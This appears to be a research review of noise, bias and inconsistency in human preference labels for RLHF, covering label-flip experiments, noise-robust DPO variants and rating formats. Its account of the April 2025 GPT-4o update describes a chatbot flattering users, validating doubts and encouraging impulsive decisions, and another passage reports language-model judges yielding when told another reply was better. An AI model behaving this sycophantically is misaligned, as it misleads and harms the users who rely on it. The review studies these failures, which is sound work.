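A retest can itself make people less consistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that long annotation tasks increase carelessness and distraction, and that people tend to relax their standards when tired. This would matter most if tired people all favoured the same kind of reply, such as shorter ones.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress could have a similar effect. It hypothesizes that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. The paper describes a way to audit for this but doesn't measure any annotators.

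In its model, if a fraction *f* of the answers come from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing a reply by δ, the reply's overall win rate rises by *f*δ. If strain affects a fifth of the answers and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, the win rate rises by three points, as in the example of the shorter reply. The rise is the same whether or not the annotators work independently.

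Shared working conditions create a further problem, because people on the same team may tend to err together. If *N* annotators give one answer each and work in teams of *n*, and the correlation between teammates' answers is ρ, they provide as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 1,000 annotators in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 48. The three-point shift stays the same size, but the standard error rises from 1.6 points to about 7, so the shift is much harder to detect.

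These numbers are illustrative. The paper says that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Most of the evidence it cites on strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Its most direct prediction is that the more of this material annotators have seen, the more they prefer comforting replies. Testing this requires records of each annotator's past work, which outside researchers usually can't get.

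A developer could start with a simpler test: repeating some comparisons early and late in a shift. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeats make up 5% to 8% of each annotator's questions, with at least 15 to 20 per person. That is enough to catch someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful annotators. With 20 repeats, a person whose answers match 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 70% or 90%. Pooling the repeats across many annotators would show more precisely whether people become less consistent during a shift, and whether their answers move in the same direction.

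## What unstable and biased labels do to the trained system

Inconsistent answers matter in practice only if they affect the trained system. Wu argues in *Aligning to Illusions* that they often do, and that the usual tests miss the damage.

### Choice blindness

In the original choice-blindness experiment, published in 2005, people picked the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected.

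Wu ran an online version in which 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected reply as the person's choice, with a question about why it was better. In 182 of 200 cases (91%), people didn't object to the swap.

However, people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped pictures on a computer screen, measured people's pupils, and afterwards asked them to point out the swapped pairs. People correctly identified about two thirds of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and their pupils had widened at unreported swaps too, a sign of surprise. Many had assumed they'd pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. The share identified was 83% for colour photographs but only 29% for black-and-white faces, so the result depends a good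 deal on how memorable the items are.

Wu's own data support the same conclusion. A swap counted as detected only if the person explicitly said that the reply was the wrong one. Of the 182 explanations without such a statement, 69 described the reply that the person had originally chosen, 42 described the swapped one, and 71 were too vague to match with either. The people who gave those 69 explanations may not have noticed the swap, but they evidently remembered something they liked about their first choice.

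A person can have a mild but stable preference for one of two acceptable replies and not bother to check which one appears on the next page, so even a swap they truly missed doesn't show that their first choice was arbitrary. To test that, researchers would have to ask the question again, as in the small retest where people repeated 68% of their preferences after three days. The 91% figure also isn't an estimate of how many training labels are wrong, since nobody secretly swaps annotators' answers in ordinary work.

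Wu also tried the swaps on fifteen language models that might replace human judges. Removing a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation could raise the share of swaps the model accepted from almost none to more than half. Nearly all the models agreed when told that the other reply was better. Developers therefore can't assume that a language model's judgements will be more stable than a person's.

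### What random flips do to a reward model

Wu tested how much label error a reward model can tolerate by reversing the labels of randomly chosen pairs in a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and training on the result. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the model scores the preferred reply above the rejected one, on test pairs with their original labels. Using a curve fitted to the results, Wu estimated that the margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for a model with 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for one with 2 billion.

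Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, fell only slightly when a small share of labels was flipped. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%.

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a sign of damage, though. Suppose 90% of people prefer *A* to *B*, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 2.2. If 18.75% of the labels are flipped at random, the share for *A* becomes

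0.8125 × 0.9 + 0.1875 × 0.1 = 0.75,

and the gap falls to 1.1. A perfect learner with unlimited data would therefore also report half the margin, because the labels have become less reliable. It would still put *A* first. Random flips at any rate below 50% shrink a majority but never reverse it, so the small early losses in accuracy are what the hidden-score view would predict.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found the same pattern in four data sets. As they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% instead of reversing. On one data set, the model had been overconfident, so flipping 30% of the labels brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

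One paper concludes that reward models are very robust, since models trained with 30% of labels flipped kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages overstate the robustness because guessing already gets half the answers right. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it means scoring 55%, which loses about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

A halved margin can also weaken the chatbot's training. In RLHF, the best policy depends on the score divided by β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving every score therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and the chatbot changes less than the developer intended. A developer who notices this can lower β to compensate, but that won't restore information lost to the flips.

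To make up for the lost information, the developer needs more labels. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped, every majority's lead shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and for a close pair the number of answers needed to detect that lead grows by

1 / (1 − 2ε)².

Compared with labels that never flip, training needs 1.6 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy at a flip rate of 10%, about 6 times as many at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With a fixed data set, we should therefore expect accuracy to fall slightly at low flip rates and collapse as the rate nears 50%.

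In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained chatbots and summarisers with DPO. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators so that they could control the share of wrong labels. When that share was below 30%, raising it by ten percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate against the model it started from by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training on labels that were 45% wrong still helped a little, while training on completely random labels made the model worse.

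Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of the labels in real preference data are wrong, which would put some data sets close to the steep part of the curve. But they count a label as wrong if it differs from a reference judgement, such as an expert's, so the estimate includes labels from people who have different tastes.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect random noise to slow learning without changing its general course. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that training can raise the true reward by at most

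σ √( 2 min( *K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*) ) ).

Here σ is the spread in quality among replies, *K* caps how far the policy may move from its starting point, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the fraction of replies that suit a given prompt. Random noise doesn't change the limit, although it affects how close a learner gets to it. The experiments, which again used a large reward model as the annotator, also followed the predicted curve when the labels were noisy. Extra data raise the limit slowly. If *p* is 1 and *K* is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40%.

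### Two results that look more alarming

Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of many replies, then scored the chosen replies with a separate reward model. Choosing with a model trained on the original labels raised this score by 0.335. Choosing with a model trained after half the labels had been flipped did not raise this score, even though that model's own scores kept rising as it had more replies to choose from.

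Neither result is surprising. A binary label that is wrong half the time contains no information, so the model couldn't have learned which replies were better. The scores rose because the highest of many numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few, even if the numbers are random. For draws from a bell curve, the expected maximum is 1.0 standard deviations above the average with four draws and 1.8 with sixteen. The experiment is still a useful warning to developers who judge progress by the reward model's own scores, but they could also have seen the problem in pairwise accuracy, which had fallen by 17 points.

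Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins did far more harm than flipping the 30% with the largest. This is harder to explain than the other result because the Bradley-Terry model suggests the opposite. Reversing every label on a pair that splits people 55 to 45 changes the share who prefer *A* by only 10 points, while reversing a 95 to 5 pair changes it by 90.

Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a simulated annotator that made most of its mistakes on close pairs did about as much harm as one that made the same number of mistakes at random. Their annotator was undecided about close pairs and answered them almost at random, whereas Wu reversed all of the chosen labels. Real annotators are more likely to be undecided than reliably wrong about close pairs, so Gao and colleagues' version seems more realistic.

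A learner can't always tell from a label's margin whether to flip it. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest measured preference harmed its reward model, and that reversing their labels improved it. The paper takes this to mean that many of those labels were wrong.

### Losses built for noisy labels

If developers know something about how labels go wrong, they can build that knowledge into the training loss. The simplest way is to assume that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. Label smoothing, known as cDPO when applied to DPO, treats the recorded winner as the true winner with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 20%, training stops pushing the two replies apart once the model gives the recorded winner an 80% chance of being the true winner.

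Robust DPO goes further and tries to remove the effect of the flips altogether. Write *L* for the ordinary DPO loss on the label as recorded and *L*′ for the loss if the label were reversed. The formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

( (1 − ε)*L* − ε*L*′ ) / (1 − 2ε).

This works because the errors cancel on average. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels are right, and the expression above gives their loss. The other ε are wrong, so *L* and *L*′ swap places in the expression. When you add the two cases, weighted by how often they occur, the *L*′ terms cancel and the *L* terms add up to *L*, the loss on a correct label. But the individual losses vary more than the uncorrected ones, so the method needs a lot of data, and you also have to know ε. If ε is 50%, the formula divides by zero.

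A single flip rate is a convenient assumption but probably a false one. As *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out, people disagree more about complicated or ambiguous prompts. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore give each pair its own flip rate. If *p* is the probability that people truly prefer the recorded winner and ε is the flip rate for that pair, the probability of the recorded label is

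(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*).

A small model estimates ε from how long the replies are, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the language model currently scores them. Training alternates between improving this estimate and improving the language model.

The methods differ most in how they treat a label that contradicts what the model has already learned. The table, calculated from Xu and colleagues' formulas, shows how strongly one label pushes the model toward the recorded answer when the flip rate is 20%. A negative number means training moves the model away from that answer.

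| Method | Model gives the recorded winner a 5% chance | 50% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Separate flip rate for each pair | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Xu and colleagues' method nearly ignores a label that contradicts a confident model. This helps when the label is a mistake, but labels that reflect an unusual preference then do little to correct the model.

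In a test of the method, 40% of the labels were flipped on purpose. A program scored each pair of replies on features such as length and reversed the label of every pair that scored above a threshold. On one data set, a small language model trained on these labels picked the better reply 52% of the time with ordinary DPO, 48% with robust DPO and 71% with the proposed method. These flips hurt ordinary DPO much more than random flips usually do, because they made most labels wrong for some kinds of reply. For those replies, the model learned the opposite of the true preference.

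These results show that a learner can undo flips that follow a pattern it is able to represent. They are weaker evidence about human mistakes, because the model that detected the flips was of the same type as the program that made them, although the detector saw fewer features. On the same data set without added flips, the method raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, but its replies won no more often than ordinary DPO's.

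The recorded answers alone aren't enough to tell errors from preferences. If 70% of labels favour the longer of two replies, perhaps 70% of people prefer it and nobody makes mistakes. Or perhaps 90% prefer it and a quarter of the labels are flipped, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 is also 0.7. The method distinguishes between these explanations by assuming that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that flips happen afterwards for outside reasons such as distraction, and that the chosen features predict the flips. The proof that its estimated flip rates converge also assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences correctly.

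Assuming that labels contain errors can do harm when they don't. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on giving less weight to labels that look unreliable, found in simulations that methods can end up with larger errors because they assume some labels are flipped. A method that discounts surprising labels faces a related risk if those labels come from a minority with different tastes.

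### Biases that more answers can't remove

Training can turn a slight bias among annotators into a strong bias in the chatbot. Suppose two replies are equally good, but 55% of annotators prefer one because it is 100 words longer. The Bradley-Terry model converts that 55% into a score gap of 0.2. If β is 0.1 and the starting model produces both replies equally often, the best policy under RLHF produces the longer one e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the shorter one, or 88% of the time.

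Wu found a correlation of 0.16 between reward scores and reply length even without added errors. Flipping 30% of the labels at random raised the correlation to 0.29. Random errors may weaken what the model learns about accuracy or relevance more than what it learns about length, which is easier to pick up. If so, errors that favour neither reply can still strengthen the trained model's bias.

A longer reply may score higher because it contains more useful detail, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove bias. Researchers could test for bias by adding words to a reply without adding content and seeing whether its score rises. Subtracting a fixed penalty for length is easier, but it would also lower the scores of replies that are longer for a good reason.

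A confident tone could have a similar effect when annotators can't check the facts. Suppose annotators compare a false reply that sounds certain with a true one that admits some doubt. If 30% know the answer and choose the true reply, while three quarters of the rest choose the false one, the false reply wins 52.5% of the time. Hiring more annotators of the same kind wouldn't change the result, but hiring people who know the subject would. These figures are illustrative and don't show how common the bias is.

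A well-documented case of excessive agreement is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

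A modest change in the weight given to user ratings can be enough to make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on user ratings, and the flattering one scores 0.4 and 1. If user ratings count half as much as the main signal, the honest reply wins by 1 to 0.9. If they count 70% as much, the flattering reply wins by 1.1 to 1, even though neither signal has changed and no annotator has made a new mistake.

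OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The trial measured success partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so any liking for agreeable replies would have improved both the trial results and the training reward.

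We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment and also named other changes, including how the model used memory and newer data. It didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which suggests another possible cause. A user may sincerely like a flattering reply at the time and still be worse off after following its advice. In that case the thumbs-up accurately records what the user liked, so treating it as a noisy label wouldn't help.

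## Which questions get more reliable answers?

Two annotators may contradict themselves equally often for different reasons. One may have no settled preference between the replies. The other may have a preference but find it hard to report because the scale is vague, the replies are nearly equal, or the form has no option for "about the same". A better question will help only the second annotator, so developers need to know how much of the inconsistency comes from the annotators and how much from the way the question is asked.

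Some people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, which shows that the format of a question can change the answer. This conflict doesn't show which format is more reliable.

### Stars against choices

Developers often ask for comparisons because they believe people compare more reliably than they rate. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Robot Task Learning* by having 30 people teach a robot to swing a cup and catch a ball tied to it. One group gave each movement one to five stars, and after every ten movements the robot shifted towards those with the most stars. The other group watched movements in pairs, and the robot adopted whichever the person preferred.

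The robots learned faster from choices, but that could have been because the two groups' robots used different learning algorithms. The researchers therefore reran both algorithms 30 times each, using cameras to measure how close the ball came to the cup.

| Source of feedback | Measure | Star method | Choice method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Movements up to the first catch | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| People | Share of movements that caught the ball | 18% | 30% |
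| Cameras | Movements up to the first catch | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Cameras | Share of movements that caught the ball | 25% | 19% |

With cameras, the star method produced more catches, and the small difference in first catches could easily be chance. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people gave better feedback when they made comparisons. Interviews suggest one reason is that people who gave stars often began by rewarding near misses and later reserved high marks for catches, while nobody in the comparison group reported changing strategy.

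However, the cameras gave the star method an exact distance, while people had only five levels. This coarse scale, rather than shifting standards, may explain some of the star method's poor result with people. Rounding the camera distances to five levels would have tested this.

*Generating Labels for Regression of Subjective Constructs using Triplet Embeddings* (Mundnich, Booth and colleagues, 2019) used a task with a known right answer. In earlier work, nine people had watched a green screen change in brightness and tracked it with a slider. Mundnich and colleagues instead showed online workers three frames and asked which of two was closer in shade to the third. They then used ordinal embedding to place the frames on a line.

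For one video, the line had a correlation of 0.975 with the true brightness, compared with 0.906 for the best combination of slider ratings. For the other video, the correlations were 0.971 for the line and 0.975 for the slider ratings. The first video had stretches of constant brightness, during which people kept correcting the slider.

The comparisons took far more work. The first video lasts 267 seconds, so nine people could track it with a slider in 40 minutes of combined time. The triplet method used 47,052 answers, which would take 39 hours at three seconds each. Half as many answers gave nearly the same result. A real-time slider also measures how quickly people react, so these results are only weak evidence against ratings given at people's own pace.

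### When ratings win

Suppose a person perceives each item's value with some random error, as in Thurstone's model, and can report what she perceives on a consistent scale. Her ratings of two items then show which one she prefers and how large the difference seemed to her, whereas a choice between them shows only which one she prefers.

When two items are nearly equal, a learner needs about 1.6 (π/2) times as many choices as pairs of ratings to estimate the gap between them with the same precision. If the better item wins 98% of the time, the learner needs nearly eight times as many, because almost every choice favors the same item.

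When a rater's standard shifts between ratings, it adds a second error to each rating, on top of the error in perception. For near-ties, ratings lose their advantage once the standard deviation of this second error exceeds about three quarters of that of the perception error. Always marking two points too high does no harm if the same person rates both items, because the extra points cancel when the learner subtracts one rating from the other.

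Some rating scales do seem to stay steady. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people rate pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 100, with some reading the replies and others hearing them in a synthetic voice. Average ratings didn't drift over the 20 prompts each person judged. The prompts came in random order, whereas Hindemith and colleagues' robot improved as people taught it, giving those people a reason to raise their standards.

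### Ties and strength of preference

Participants in Broukhim and colleagues' study rated two replies, then chose a winner or declared a tie. On average, the two ratings differed by three or four points when participants declared a tie and by 42 points when they chose a winner.

A learner can model ties by assuming that people declare one when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold τ. If σ is the Bradley-Terry curve and Δ is the gap in hidden scores, then

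P(*A* wins) = σ(Δ − τ) and P(*B* wins) = σ(−Δ − τ),

and the remaining probability belongs to a tie. With τ = 1, two equal replies tie 46% of the time, and replies two points apart tie 22% of the time. A tie is therefore evidence that the gap is small.

After collecting ratings, developers sometimes count small differences as ties, for example those under 20 points. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, this rule would turn about half of the listeners' stated preferences into ties, because the median difference among listeners who picked a winner was 20 points. It would affect fewer of the readers' preferences, because their median difference was 34 points.

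Another option is to ask how strongly a person prefers one item. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studies a version in which people place a slider between two robot movements. If the reward is a weighted sum of a movement's features, the learner can infer from a choice only that the chosen movement has the higher reward, which leaves a whole region of possible weights. If people answered without error, a slider position short of either end would also give the size of the difference in reward. With two features, the possible weights would then lie on a line. Real people don't place a slider that precisely, so this method also depends on people using the scale consistently.

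### What response times add

When a preference is strong, choices give little information about how strong it is, because nearly everyone picks the better item whether it is much better or only clearly better. Response times can help distinguish these cases. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two limits, one for each item. The evidence drifts towards the better item at an average rate equal to the score gap Δ, with random fluctuations. With the limits at +½ and −½, choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the average response time is tanh(Δ/2) / (2Δ).

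| Score gap | Better item wins | Average time (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.08 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.04 |

Between gaps of 6 and 12, the win rate hardly changes but the time halves. Between gaps of 0 and 1, the choices change much more than the time does, so response times help most with strong preferences. If *z* is +1 when the person chooses *A* and −1 when she chooses *B*, and *t* is the response time, a learner can recover the gap from the averages:

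Δ = ½ × (average *z*) / (average *t*).

In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun and colleagues use this formula to correct the bias in their one-layer network. The network averages a new person's answers and applies the same linear step for everyone. Average choices level off as preferences become stronger, and no single linear step can undo that curve for every person. Dividing by the average response time removes the curve. Sun and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks to zero as the number of questions and the number of people answering each one grow, provided those people all share the same preferences. Dividing a single answer by its own response time would not work, because a quick guess would look like a very strong preference.

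In another test of the idea, 42 people chose between two pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one item from the chosen pair at random. A larger network was given 16 choices from people it hadn't trained on and predicted their other choices. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. With only four choices, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.5%.

Response times are harder to interpret for chatbot replies because people spend much of the time reading or listening. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, listeners took 136 seconds per prompt on average and readers took 79. Both groups sped up during the session, while their ratings stayed stable. If a learner treated faster responses as a sign of stronger preferences, its estimates of preference strength would wrongly rise over the session. It would need to adjust for reply length and practice.

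### A comparison in words

A person can also say what should change. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a robot shows one movement and the person types a remark such as "move farther from the stove". One network turns movements into vectors and another does the same for remarks. The networks are trained together so that a remark's vector points from one movement's vector towards that of another movement that differs in the way the remark describes.

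Adding the remark's vector to the movement's vector gives a vector for an imagined, improved movement. The reward model is then trained with the Bradley-Terry formula to score the improved movement above the original. It is also trained to score this movement above ones improved in other ways, on the assumption that people mention the change that matters most to them.

Ten people tried both methods on a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. After 20 remarks or 20 comparisons, they gave higher ratings to the movements learned from remarks. The advantage over the whole session was statistically significant. Remarks also took 11% less time per question despite the typing, because people watched one movement instead of two. Even so, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than remarks (six).

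In a remark, a person names the feature that matters, which a learner otherwise has to infer from many choices. But Hirota and colleagues had already trained their system on sentences about speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, so it was well prepared for what people were likely to say. They also didn't ask anyone about the same movement twice to check whether the remark would be the same. Their results therefore suggest that people can teach a system faster with remarks, but don't show that people give remarks more consistently than choices.

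### Choosing which question to ask

Active learning methods that select the questions with the most uncertain answers tend to select near-ties, which people answer least accurately. Mundnich and colleagues measured accuracy for the three workers who had answered the most triplets. The workers' accuracy increased with the difference between the two distances being compared, closely following a logistic curve that starts at chance.

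Hirota and colleagues choose questions with a formula that Bıyık and others had applied to pairwise comparisons in 2019, in a paper called *Asking Easy Questions*. For a question *Q*,

information gain = H(answer | *Q*) − E[ H(answer | *Q*, ξ) ].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and ξ is one possible reward function for the person. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew her reward function, averaged over the reward functions that are still plausible.

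Suppose that two versions are equally plausible, and the learner is considering three questions.

| Chance of choosing *A* under each version | Learner's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 95% and 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

A learner that considered only its own uncertainty would rate all three questions equally. The first is useless, because the person would be guessing whichever version is right. The third is easy for her to answer, and her answer would almost settle which version is right. Query by committee, which selects items on which several models disagree, would also avoid the first question.

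The formula works only if the learner uses a realistic estimate of how often people make mistakes. If people actually chose *A* 70% and 30% of the time in the last row, instead of 95% and 5%, the gain would be only 0.12 bits.

Hirota and colleagues found that this kind of selection beat random questions in tests with simulated people. With ten real people who gave remarks, it produced slightly better ratings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers suggest there was little room for improvement, since the robot had only 32 movements to show and each person saw 20 of them.

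Active selection also affects how consistent annotators appear, because people contradict themselves more often on close pairs. A developer who switches from random pairs to close ones could therefore see consistency drop sharply even if the annotators haven't changed. To compare two teams or formats fairly, developers need to use the same pairs for both.

### How many annotators

Broukhim and colleagues measured how well people agreed with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. For a single rater, it was 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text. If one rater's figure is *r*, the figure for the average of *k* raters is

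*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With about nine raters per reply, the study reached a reliability of 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, though the difference could be chance. By a common convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good, so text fell just short of good. Three listeners or four readers are enough to reach 0.5, while reaching 0.9 would take about 20 listeners or 29 readers.

Nine may be too few for preference training, which depends on the difference between two replies to the same prompt. The intraclass correlation covers all 200 replies in the study, so it rises if people agree that the replies to one prompt are better than the replies to another. A difference between two replies to the same prompt can be much harder to establish, and a close pair can need hundreds of answers to show a clear majority.

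The right number of answers per pair also depends on what the answers are for. A budget for nine thousand answers can cover a thousand pairs nine times each or nine thousand pairs once each. A reward model can average out random errors across pairs, so covering more pairs once each may well be better for training. A test set needs repeated answers, because an error there can make a good system look bad.

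Broukhim and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which prompts need more raters. People tended to agree more when GPT-4o gave two replies very different ratings, although the correlation was only 0.38 for text and 0.23 for audio. One person's ratings gave the same winner as the full panel's 76% to 78% of the time on prompts where GPT-4o's ratings differed most, but only 49% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, on prompts where they differed least.

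### Reading against listening

The same study compared the winners chosen by readers and listeners, using each group's average ratings. The two groups agreed on only 53 of the 100 prompts, where chance agreement would be about 50.

Listening may not have changed the preference on all 47 prompts. Many pairs were close, so two separate groups of nine readers might also have disagreed often. Broukhim and colleagues don't report a comparison between two groups of readers, which would show how much disagreement to expect without a change of format.

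They have other evidence that the format matters. Their statistical model fitted significantly better when the effect of listening could vary between prompts, typically by about 13 points in either direction. The winner also differed between formats on 68% of prompts that made sense only after the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the others. Random error alone would rarely produce disagreement much above 50%.

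Length may explain part of the difference. Readers and listeners both rated longer replies higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, who can see at a glance how long a reply is. In their written reasons, readers more often mentioned detail, while listeners more often mentioned helping the user. Developers commonly build training data for voice assistants by converting text replies to speech and keeping the readers' preferences. These results suggest that they should collect new preferences from listeners, particularly for replies that depend on the earlier conversation.
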